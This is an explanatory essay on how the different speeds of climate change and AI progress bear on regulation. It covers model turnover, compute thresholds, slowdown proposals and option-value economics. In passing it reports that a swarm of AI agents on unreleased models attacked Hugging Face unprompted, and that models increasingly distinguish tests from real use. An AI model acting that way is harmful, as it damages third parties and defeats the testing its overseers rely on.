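# The timescale mismatch between climate change and AI progress

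## How fast the climate and AI each change

Climate change is the long-term warming of the Earth caused by people, mainly through burning fossil fuels. AI progress is the growth in what artificial intelligence systems can do. People who think about rules for AI often look to climate policy as a model or a warning, because both pose risks that cross borders and that no government can contain alone. But warming unfolds over decades, while developers replace their leading AI models within months. People disagree about whether this difference in pace undermines the comparison, and much of the disagreement depends on which pace they mean.

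### Why warming is slow

Carbon dioxide (CO2) accumulates in the air. Plants, soils and seawater absorb roughly half of what people emit, but much of the rest stays in the air for centuries, so today's concentration reflects emissions since the start of industry. If emissions fall a little, the concentration still rises. People currently emit about 42 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), an annual update that follows the methods of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

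The extra CO2 lets less heat escape to space, so the planet takes in more energy than it gives off. Forster and colleagues put the surplus at 1.12 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface, averaged over 2013 to 2025. Between 1971 and 2018, the ocean took up about 91% of the surplus heat, land 5%, ice 3% and the atmosphere 1%. Water needs a lot of heat to warm by one degree, and mixing carries some of the heat far down. The layer between 700 and 2,000 metres has warmed markedly since the 1990s. The surface therefore warms more slowly than it would on a planet without deep oceans.

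The long-term temperature rise from CO2 is nearly proportional to the total CO2 that people have emitted, at roughly 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. A year of emissions at the present rate therefore adds about 0.02°C. That is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the weather, and so is the benefit of one year's good policy.

Some parts of the climate react faster. Burning fuel also releases aerosols, fine particles that mostly reflect sunlight and drop out of the lower air within days or weeks. They offset part of the warming, so when countries clean up their air, that warming soon appears. Forster and colleagues attribute the speedup in human-caused warming since the 2000s mainly to falling aerosol emissions.

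In 2025 the world was 1.39°C (±0.13°C) warmer than in 1850–1900, the usual pre-industrial baseline. Human activity caused nearly all of that warming (1.37°C). Human-caused warming increased by 0.27°C per decade over 2016–2025, with a likely range of 0.2 to 0.4°C, and at this rate it will reach 1.5°C around 2030. Single years vary more than the trend does, and 2024, at 1.51°C, was warmer than 2025. The trend also changes over time. Observed warming was 0.19°C per decade between 1980 and 2020, according to the IPCC's last assessment, and 0.30°C per decade over the latest ten years, although a ten-year trend is noisier than a forty-year one.

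### How often the leading AI model changes

The AI models discussed here are programs whose behaviour depends on their parameters, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust by training the model on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. A new model generation begins when a developer releases a successor that uses more computing power or better training methods.

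Version names are a poor guide to how long that takes, because releases are unevenly spaced and vary in how much they improve. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4 (March 2023), then released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 by the following April. On 17 November 2026 it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 5.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, according to the company's own figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

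A more informative measure is which model is the most capable on a given day and how long it stays on top. Capability here means what a system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale. Results on hard benchmarks carry more information about general capability, and Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from the overlapping results of many models. The scale has no upper limit, and its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

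GPT-4 led this index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. Epoch AI puts their median time in the lead at about seven weeks. Of the 17, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times", which is true of models but not of companies. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI held the lead for about seven months, between April and November 2025, while its top model changed three times, from o3 to o3-pro, then GPT-5, then GPT-5 Pro. Epoch also counts any higher score as a change of leader, however small the gain. GPT-5 Pro displaced GPT-5 by half a point, on estimates that are uncertain by several points. Epoch says several of the models would have led for moderately longer if only statistically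 significant gains counted. Rankings also vary by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* placed that model first overall at 166 but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

So turnover measures how crowded the competition is as much as how fast AI is improving. The slope of the index is probably a better measure of speed. The first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since then, or about two points every seven weeks. It also finds that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024. The lead has continued to change hands since the June count. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's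 Gemini 4 Carbon, though on a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

### Four clocks

Human-caused warming advances by about 0.004°C in the seven weeks that a typical leading AI model stays in the lead. This comparison is uneven because it sets an effect (temperature) against a cause (the capability of the models that firms release). Each field also changes on several timescales at once. The table separates four of them and gives only orders of magnitude.

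| Clock | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying cause | CO2 builds up in the air over decades to centuries | Frontier capability rises over weeks to months |
| Visible effect | Decades for average temperature, a century or more for sea level, days for a single heatwave | Months in software security; unsettled for the economy as a whole |
| Spread through society | Decades to replace power plants, vehicles and heating | Months from one developer to another; years to decades for firms and governments, in dispute |
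| Institutional response | Years for a scientific assessment, decades for treaties | Days to months for a company's own rules, years for legislation |

CO2 has built up over generations, but some climate deadlines are only years away. Forster and colleagues estimate that from the start of 2026 people could emit another 130 billion tonnes of CO2 and keep an even chance of holding warming to 1.5°C. At the present rate, they will use up that allowance in a little more than three years, so the decisions that determine whether the world stays within the 1.5°C limit fall within one or two terms of an elected government.

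The visible effects of climate change differ just as much in speed. Earth System Science Data's summary, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), puts the rise in sea level at 23 cm since 1901, an average of under 2 mm a year, though the rate is increasing. A marine heatwave comes and goes within a season, so someone who fishes for a living may well notice it long before the rise in sea level. The number of days with marine heatwaves more than tripled between 1991 and 2025.

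AI's clearest quick effect so far is in software security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Twenty-one notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the model's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch says only that AI appears to be finding flaws at scale. Anthropic's partners had also been using the model before the announcement, so the lag is longer than two months. The count covers disclosed flaws, many of which the organisations may have fixed before anyone could exploit them. Even so, a lag of months is very short compared with anything in the climate column except the weather.

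Other effects of AI are much harder to see, because they depend on diffusion, the spread of a technology into use by people, firms and governments. Capability passes quickly between developers. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, by Epoch AI's measure. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own office, none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index. The test covered one employer with its own kind of work, so it can't settle how fast AI will spread, but it does show that a model can top the index and still fall short of the standard for an employee.

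Slow diffusion of replacements for fossil fuels is bad for the climate, because every year of delay adds to the stock of CO2. AI is itself the source of both the benefits and the harms, so its slow diffusion might be welcome if it gives people time to prepare.

Climate and AI differ least in how fast their institutions move. The IPCC published the physical-science volume of its last assessment in 2021, and the next assessment is due around 2028. Governments agreed the United Nations climate convention in 1992 and the Paris Agreement, with its 1.5°C goal, in 2015. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Between those dates, OpenAI released GPT-4, which led the field for almost a year before losing the lead. Legislation took years in both fields, but AI models change far more in three years than the climate does.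 Companies can act faster than legislators. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, to approved customers. Such a rule needs no legislation, but the company can also withdraw it.

"Climate is slow, AI is fast" is therefore true of some comparisons and doubtful for others, so the claim means little unless the speaker specifies what is being compared. The underlying cause changes much faster in AI, as does at least one kind of visible effect. Nobody yet knows which spreads through society faster, and legislation moves at a broadly similar speed in both fields. The slogan misleads when it compares a cause in one field with the spread through society in the other. The same error could make climate change look faster, for example if a speaker compared the three years left in the 1.5°C carbon budget with the decades that AI may need to change the economy.

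Change can become unavoidable before it happens. Commitment is the moment when a later outcome can no longer be prevented, or the amount of change that is already unavoidable; realisation is the period over which the committed change happens. The ocean will keep expanding and ice will keep melting for centuries after emissions stop, so people are committing their descendants to a rise in sea level that they will not live to see themselves. The gap between commitment and realisation may be far shorter for AI. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies that others have downloaded. That commitment takes a day, while its realisation could take a week or many years, depending on what users do with the model.

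Lock-in, which is weaker than commitment, occurs when past investment, rules or habits make changing course difficult or impossible. A new coal plant locks in emissions because its owners want decades of income from it, although a government could still pay them to close it. An office that has rebuilt its work around one AI system would similarly find it difficult to stop using that system.

Writers who accept most of these facts draw different conclusions. Some think AI moves too fast for the treaties and years-long assessments used in climate policy. Others think the record of climate policy is a reason to act on AI before the evidence is complete, especially since there is less time. Still others think the mismatch is smaller than it looks, because AI must spread through firms and governments before it changes much, and that may take decades.

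## The view that AI moves too fast for climate-style policy

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, told Reuters that climate change was a huge risk too, but that AI "might end up being more urgent". He had just left Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He said climate change had an obvious remedy ("just stop burning carbon"), whereas with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do", as Daniel (2023) reported in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*.

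Only Hinton's claim about urgency concerns pace. His other claim is about whether anyone knows what to do, and knowing what to do hasn't made climate change easy to stop. He also didn't conclude in 2023 that AI should slow down. He called a pause "utterly unrealistic", said China wouldn't stop if the United States did, and wanted developers to carry on while putting comparable resources into safety.

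He has since changed his mind on both points. In September 2026 he briefed US senators, and WBUR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026) introduced him as joining the call to slow AI down. In a November interview with the Guardian, he called for compulsory independent testing of models before release, similar to drug approval, with developers having to show that the benefits exceed the risks, according to Mediafax's *Un laureat Nobel avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea provoca un „Cernobîl* (2026). He also expects a "Chernobyl" by the end of 2027, meaning something like an AI-assisted attack that cuts off electricity or freezes the financial system for a week, though this is one scientist's judgement. He thinks the world will know within ten years whether people can manage AI's risks at all, according to an account of the same interview in Știrile ProTV's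 *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* (2026).

### The argument in steps

Hinton's remark is a comparison more than an argument. The argument behind this view runs roughly as follows:

1. AI capability changes substantially within months.
2. Governments take years to make major rules.
3. A rule written around one generation of models describes the next one badly.
4. So a process that suits a slow problem, with years of scientific assessment followed by years of negotiation, will produce rules for AI that are out of date when they take effect.

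The pieces come from different people, several of whom are writing about legislation in general and not about climate policy.

The usual evidence that AI capability changes within months is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour and a half and Claude Opus 4.6, a year later, at 12 hours. The company thinks that, if the trend holds, AI systems could in 2027 manage tasks that take a person weeks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives much lower figures, with coding agents able to complete some tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. It counts only tasks that agents complete reliably, which probably explains much of the gap. On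 either measure, task length at least tripled in a year.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the fullest account of how slowly governments act. He compares politicians to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for systems that outdo experts in most fields. He accepts that policy is often slow for good reasons, because governments have grave powers and should not use them hastily. But he worries that even the recent burst of policy is at least a year behind the technology. The EU's AI Act fits his account, since it took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force.

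But governments can also act within weeks. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did this with few rules and little transparency. A rule that legislators have debated and companies can read in advance takes years, but officials with existing powers can act much faster if they are willing to do without one.

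### Why compute thresholds go out of date

The training-compute threshold is the best example of a rule that fits the next generation of models poorly. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It appeals to legislators because the developer knows the figure before release and more training compute has generally meant a more capable model. Under the AI Act, a model counts by default as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or ten trillion trillion.

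A threshold of this kind works best if training determines what a model can do. The first reasoning models came out a month after the AI Act entered into force. They rely on inference-time scaling, which means using more computing power to answer a question. Bengio and colleagues credit the technique with particularly large improvements on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Computing power used to answer users' questions doesn't count as training, so a model below the threshold can outperform an older one above it. The same model can also be more or less capable depending on how long its user lets it run.

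This makes the threshold less useful, but still worth having. Bengio and colleagues also find that extra computing power in initial training still improves models, so models trained with a lot of it deserve close scrutiny. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation and can also cover models that fall below it. Amodei himself wants compulsory testing for models above a compute threshold. In his plan, the threshold only determines which models are tested. Whether a model is too dangerous to release depends on the test results, so a badly chosen threshold does less damage.

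A tonne of CO2 emitted in 2026 warms the planet about as much as a tonne emitted in 2015, so an emissions limit set in tonnes keeps its meaning for decades. AI regulators have no comparable unit. This may be a bigger obstacle than speed, because if there were a stable measure of how dangerous a model is, legislators could write it into law however fast the models improved.

Lists of safety requirements go out of date too. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly had this problem with its own voluntary rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Requirements that hardly matter end up taking most of the effort (he says 95%), while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. Statutes are much harder to rewrite than a company's policy. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes an earlier warning from Amodei about rules that look important in advance but "turn out to be silly in retrospect".

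One option is to write rules for future models instead of present ones. Amodei (2023) urged a Senate committee to do this by setting policy for where the technology would be in two to three years. But he said in 2026 that Anthropic had sought only transparency laws in those years, because nobody knew what form the risks would take and rules written in advance might have missed them. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

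### Speeding up the institutions

In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (August 2026), Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, pictures AI as a steep curve and society's capacity to absorb change as a gradual slope beneath it. She says earlier industrial revolutions had the same gap, but a smaller one. She doesn't think anyone can flatten the curve "by decree", so she argues for faster institutions that can keep up with it.

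She models her proposal on the Paris Agreement, which she values as a "living framework" in which governments make voluntary commitments, measure the results, update the commitments regularly and put pressure on one another. Because the United States and China distrust each other, she would add testing, limits and verification from nuclear arms control. Governments would agree to use common definitions of frontier models, make incident reporting compulsory and require independent tests for systems that could threaten areas such as biological safety or critical infrastructure. Technical bodies would regularly review all this, and political bodies would impose consequences on those who ignored their commitments.

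Palacio agrees that AI is outrunning law but still models her plan on a climate treaty, so she fits awkwardly in this camp. Her plan isn't meant to gain time, and much depends on how often its reviews would happen, which she doesn't specify. Governments renew their Paris pledges every five years. If models continue to stay in the lead for about seven weeks each, the leading model would change about 37 times between rounds of pledges.

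### Slowing the technology

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 2026) and later more than 1,300. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The signatories fear that companies are close to automating AI research, which could accelerate progress. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

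The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, but they did not ask anyone to use it yet and specified no timeframe. Competition is one reason to turn to the government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no single company can risk slowing down alone.

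The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, considers "pacing" too vague to be a policy and has proposed a more definite version. Regulators would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what threshold. Once a company crossed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from that research to safety work or useful applications. The plan would limit a future acceleration but need not slow current progress, and AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

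In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for an actual slowdown. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators.

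Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. Models were then too weak to show the behaviour that worries him now, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He also applies the argument from speed to his own plan, writing that laws take time, so companies should set standards voluntarily while legislators work (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Amodei has a commercial interest here, since a general slowdown would also bind Anthropic's rivals. His proposal depends on the US and Chinese governments, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's development,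 as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

By November, Amodei (2026) had a more specific mechanism, a legislated speed limit, which he outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as part of a proposed law. A company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated the resulting delay in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He assumed, generously by his own account, that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. In his model, it delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out would delay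 them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if the company kept it up throughout.

These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they cover only the waiting period, so Amodei's other measures might add to them. Still, they fall well short of a year or two. Lifland thinks even a year or two would be too little, because it will take many years to learn how to make highly capable AI safe. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. If legislation takes as long as the AI Act did, even two extra years would not be enough to write a major law from scratch, so a slowdown on Amodei's scale would help only if governments also acted faster than usual or had already started.

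### Can slow institutions still work?

A slow regulator can still be useful for a fast-moving technology if developers must wait for its permission. Amodei notes that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European approval process. Critics complain that this delays medicines, but it doesn't leave the public unprotected, because the company may not sell the drug until the regulator has finished. Hinton's plan to test models before release would work the same way, as would the agency Amodei wants, modeled on the US aviation regulator.

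Some rules also go out of date slowly. A duty to report serious incidents or to admit outside evaluators doesn't depend on how developers train their models. Legislators can set an expiry date for the parts that go out of date faster, as Lawfare recommends, or leave the details to an agency, which can revise them without a new statute.

People who hold the view reply that a regulator can't withhold permission until a law allows it to, and passing that law is the slow part. They add that approval before release would miss what happens inside companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running on unreleased models. Amodei's November outline therefore covers internal training and use as well. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes testing harder. They also argue that a country that delays its own AI companies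 may fall behind a rival that doesn't, whereas a drug sold abroad poses little threat to patients at home.

These are good reasons to doubt particular rules, but they don't show that AI moves too fast for slow lawmaking in general. Hinton and Amodei both want new laws. Their argument is strongest against statutes that fix technical details, and against any process in which governments wait for a long scientific assessment before they act. It is much weaker against a law that takes years to pass but creates a regulator able to act within weeks. If legislators had begun drafting such a law when Hinton spoke to Reuters, and had taken as long as the EU did over the AI Act, they would have finished in August 2026. Amodei responds that in 2023 the risks were still too unclear for anyone to know what to put in such a law.

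## The view that climate policy shows why to act before the evidence is complete

The same difference in speed can also support the opposite conclusion, that governments should act on AI before the evidence is complete. Governments waited on climate change until people could see the harm, and by then CO2 had been building up for generations. They have less time with AI, so waiting again would be riskier. In October 2023, five months after Hinton spoke to Reuters, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI unit, said the world must treat AI's risks as seriously as the climate crisis and must not delay its response, according to Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*, which reposted a Guardian article. He suggested starting with a body like the IPCC, but that model fits poorly with his call for speed because the IPCC takes a long time to produce each assessment.

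### Waiting for visible harm

The argument depends on harm becoming unavoidable before it appears. A government that waits to see such harm will act too late to prevent it, whether the process takes a century or a month. Warming from CO2 works this way, and harm from a dangerous open-weight model might too, but many other AI harms don't. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, so the first visible harm may still come early enough to serve as a warning.

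Josephine Schwab, who has worked on both climate and AI governance, argues for precaution in *Governing the unprecedented*. She writes that governments had decades to take precautions on climate and still faltered, and that they may have only years on AI. She compares AI to solar geoengineering, the deliberate reflection of sunlight to cool the planet. Start-ups in that field are growing quickly before governments have written adequate rules, and she argues that the chance to govern a technology shrinks quickly once it attracts investment. She also thinks our inability to forecast the next generation of AI models may be the strongest reason for precaution. But that inability also makes it hard to choose precautions, which is much the same reason Amodei gave for why Anthropic sought only transparency laws in earlier years.

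An energy-policy researcher writing in Resources in 2026 calls AI "climate change on steroids", because both risks are global and perhaps irreversible but the worst harms from AI could arrive within several years. The researcher borrows an argument from the economist Martin Weitzman, who wrote in 2014 that the worst outcomes of warming justify strong policies even if those outcomes are unlikely. For example, a 1% chance of losing 10,000 is the same average loss as a certain loss of 100. This is a good reason to spend a lot on protection, but it doesn't show which protection works, and it could justify precautions against almost any catastrophe someone can imagine. The researcher admits not knowing how likely the AI scenarios are, and adds that many of the policies climate economists recommend are still unused.

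Even a visible disaster may not lead to action. In the 2026 essay *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner recalls that many colleagues hoped a big enough crisis would force governments to act. Yet Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 did not bring change on the scale of the problem. The campaigner draws on the writer Roman Krznaric, who thinks rapid change requires a crisis, a disruptive movement and replacement ideas at the same time. On this account, AI safety has had something like a crisis in the attack on Hugging Face and has plenty of ideas, but it lacks a broad movement. The attack did have some effect, since Amodei cited it when he called for a slowdown in September. Still, if the campaigner is right about disasters, waiting for one is a poor plan even where people could still reverse the harm.

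### Which problem is harder

These writers treat climate and AI as similar problems running at different speeds. Ojanen (2024), in *Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Governance Problems*, is more careful about the differences. He complains that researchers lump climate change, infrastructure and new technology together as "long-term problems" without asking how they differ in space and time. He compares the risks of climate change and AI on eight attributes:

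- scientific certainty
- spatiality (where the effects fall)
- temporality (when they fall)
- linearity (whether effects grow in step with their causes)
- path dependence (how far earlier choices constrain later ones)
- accountability
- capacity to address the problem
- the costs involved

Ojanen concludes that climate change might be the harder long-term problem, because it creates a plainer conflict of interest between generations than AI does. People who pay to cut emissions today will be dead before much of the benefit arrives. If AI's dangers are only years away, most of the people who would pay for precautions would also be protected by them. AI's speed leaves governments less time, but it may also give voters more of a personal reason to care. That reason would be weaker if AI's effects took decades to appear.

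He still argues for precaution, which means acting against a serious harm before the science is settled. His reason is that both problems could cause irreversible lock-in, climate change by crossing a tipping point and AI through misaligned advanced systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. He limits this point to extreme scenarios, so it supports precaution only against those outcomes.

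Schwab thinks comparisons of this kind underestimate AI's pace. She criticises an unnamed study for describing AI as a "sectoral" risk with "low to medium" economic stakes. She points out that AI-driven cyberattacks and biased automated decisions are already happening, and treats misaligned systems beyond human control as a long-term risk. But she also forecasts that AI "may compress decades of risk into a few training cycles by 2027", with little evidence for the date.

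Climate change is only one of several risks that could offer lessons for AI. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, summarises a 2022 chapter by Seth Baum and three colleagues that compares AI with biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. Their lesson from global warming is mainly about corporate interests. Fossil-fuel companies tried to play down the danger, and AI companies could do the same. The AI industry has so far been less united, and the head of one leading company has publicly called for a slowdown.

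Baum and his colleagues draw four general lessons. People may not act on a risk even when it is extremely severe. Their incentives and culture shape how they see a risk, perhaps most strongly when its size is uncertain. The success of protective efforts often depends on support from the people who stand to lose from them. Wider social and political conditions shape both the risks and the response. Together, these lessons suggest that governments may fail to act early for reasons that better evidence wouldn't remove, though none of the lessons is about speed. The asteroid case is more encouraging, because policymakers came to take seriously a risk that many people had found funny.

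### The value of waiting to learn

Economists have a formal account of when to hold off on an irreversible step. It dates from 1974, when Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and separately the economist Claude Henry, studied irreversible environmental decisions. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. The owner knows what the crops would be worth but not what the forest is worth, since it may contain valuable genetic material that nobody has found yet. Clearing the forest would destroy it permanently, so an owner who waits can still clear it next year and may know more by then.

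Quasi-option value is the expected gain from postponing an irreversible decision in order to learn. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance of learning, but not a dislike of risk, because the decision-maker compares average outcomes.

The same reasoning applies to a government deciding whether to allow the deployment of an AI system (its release for general use). Suppose deployment earns 10 in the first of two periods. In the second, it either earns another 10, with probability 0.7, or causes a loss of 40, with probability 0.3. Once the system is in use, nobody can withdraw it.

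| Choice | First period | Second period | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 | 5 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 0 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 | 7 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 | 0, because deploying would average −5 | 0 |

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would compare deploying now (5) with never deploying (0) and recommend deployment. If the government can wait and find out whether the system is safe, it does better (7), because it deploys only if the system is safe. The quasi-option value is 2, the difference between 7 and the 5 available without waiting. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if the government learns something, because otherwise it gives up 5 for no return.

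Waiting gives up the first-period benefit of 10 but avoids an expected loss of 12 (0.3 × 40). In general, if *b* is the first-period benefit, *h* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss, waiting for full information is better than deploying now when *h* × *L* is greater than *b*. If the loss were 30, the expected loss would be only 9, and the government should deploy at once. If the loss is 40 but waiting might not reveal the truth, the chance that it does must exceed 71% (5 divided by 7) for waiting to be worthwhile.

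Irreversibility matters just as much. If the government could withdraw the system after the first period, before it did any damage, deploying now would be worth 17, and waiting would be a mistake. Most real cases lie in between. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on whether an effect would fade by itself and whether people could undo it if they tried. It also warns that delaying can mean missing a window of opportunity.

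The same post says delay can also help because the action may become safer. In the example, the government might learn nothing about whether the system is dangerous while safety researchers use the time to reduce the probability of harm. Waiting would then be better than deploying now only if they reduced that probability from 30% to below 10%. This is close to Amodei's argument for an extra year or two, and it depends on what researchers could do with the time.

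The mathematics is less tidy when the choice is how much to do rather than whether to do it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, reports that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had recognised. But it fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

### Two irreversible losses

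"Delay" can mean opposite things in these debates. In climate politics it usually means that governments put off cutting emissions, so the irreversible process continues, whereas in the example above the government puts off the irreversible step itself. Someone who uses the theory to defend waiting has to specify which step is being delayed.

Climate policy is difficult because cutting emissions now and waiting both have irreversible consequences. Some people argue for postponing cuts because the science is improving quickly, and money spent on equipment that turns out to be unnecessary can't be recovered. The OECD points out that warming and its damage increase during the wait, so the analysis must weigh unrecoverable spending against irreversible warming. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, likewise counts both global warming and sunk investments among irreversible changes with uncertain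 costs and benefits. Whether to act early therefore depends on the size of each loss and how soon better information will arrive.

The textbook *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) states that the case for acting early depends on how quickly people learn compared with how quickly their options disappear. Waiting for information can be the best policy when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action is worth more when learning is slow and there is a risk of fast tipping.

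AI is hard to place on this scale because it changes quickly and researchers can also learn about it quickly. They can start testing a new model within days, whereas climate scientists may need decades of observations to detect a trend. But a forest stays much the same while its owner studies it, while results about the leading AI model may not apply to the one that replaces it a couple of months later. The speed of AI therefore strengthens the case for early action only if capabilities advance faster than people's understanding of them. That seems plausible for the most capable systems, but the comparison with climate can't establish it.

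For AI, the irreversible harm from restraint is mostly the loss of benefits. An economist writing in Business & Finance accepts that a pause follows from the precautionary principle and may be advisable, but objects that it would delay advances in cancer detection, safety systems and tools for disabled people. Someone who dies before a better treatment arrives can't benefit from it. The campaigner in *Notes from the other existential risk* concedes that this makes restraint much harder to defend for AI than for fossil fuels, since nobody claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. Fossil fuels did bring enormous benefits, but solar panels and wind turbines can supply much of the same energy, while advanced AI has no comparable substitute.

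The worked example also has only one decision-maker. If one country waits while another deploys a system whose harms cross borders, the country that waited loses the early benefit and suffers the harm anyway. It may still learn by watching, but it no longer controls whether the irreversible step happens. A government can therefore get the 7 in the table only if it has an agreement with its rivals or the risk stays within its own borders.

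### Models of AI adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to an economy with many sectors, in which society learns about the risks of a new technology over time. In the model, the best path of adoption is gradual and typically convex, meaning that it starts slowly and then speeds up. If the damage from misuse is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, even though faster improvement also increases the benefits. This is probably because faster improvement makes mistakes more harmful, so it is more valuable to learn about the danger before many industries depend on the technology.

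This result is probably the closest to a formal version of the view that AI's speed strengthens the case for caution. It depends on the assumption about damage, which may fit an AI system that helps attackers as much as it helps everyone else but doesn't fit one whose main fault is occasional errors. Unregulated firms adopt the technology too quickly because they don't bear all the damage. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman find that taxes alone work poorly, and suggest combining a tax with rules that restrict the technology to low-risk sectors.

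Another crucial assumption concerns how people learn. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that Arrow and Fisher's original result assumes that information arrives with time, whether or not the development goes ahead. But much of what people know about AI comes from using it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, call the first process learning by waiting and the second learning by doing. They describe Acemoglu and Lensman's model as one of learning by waiting, and a 2025 model of AI adoption by the economist Joshua Gans as one of learning by doing.

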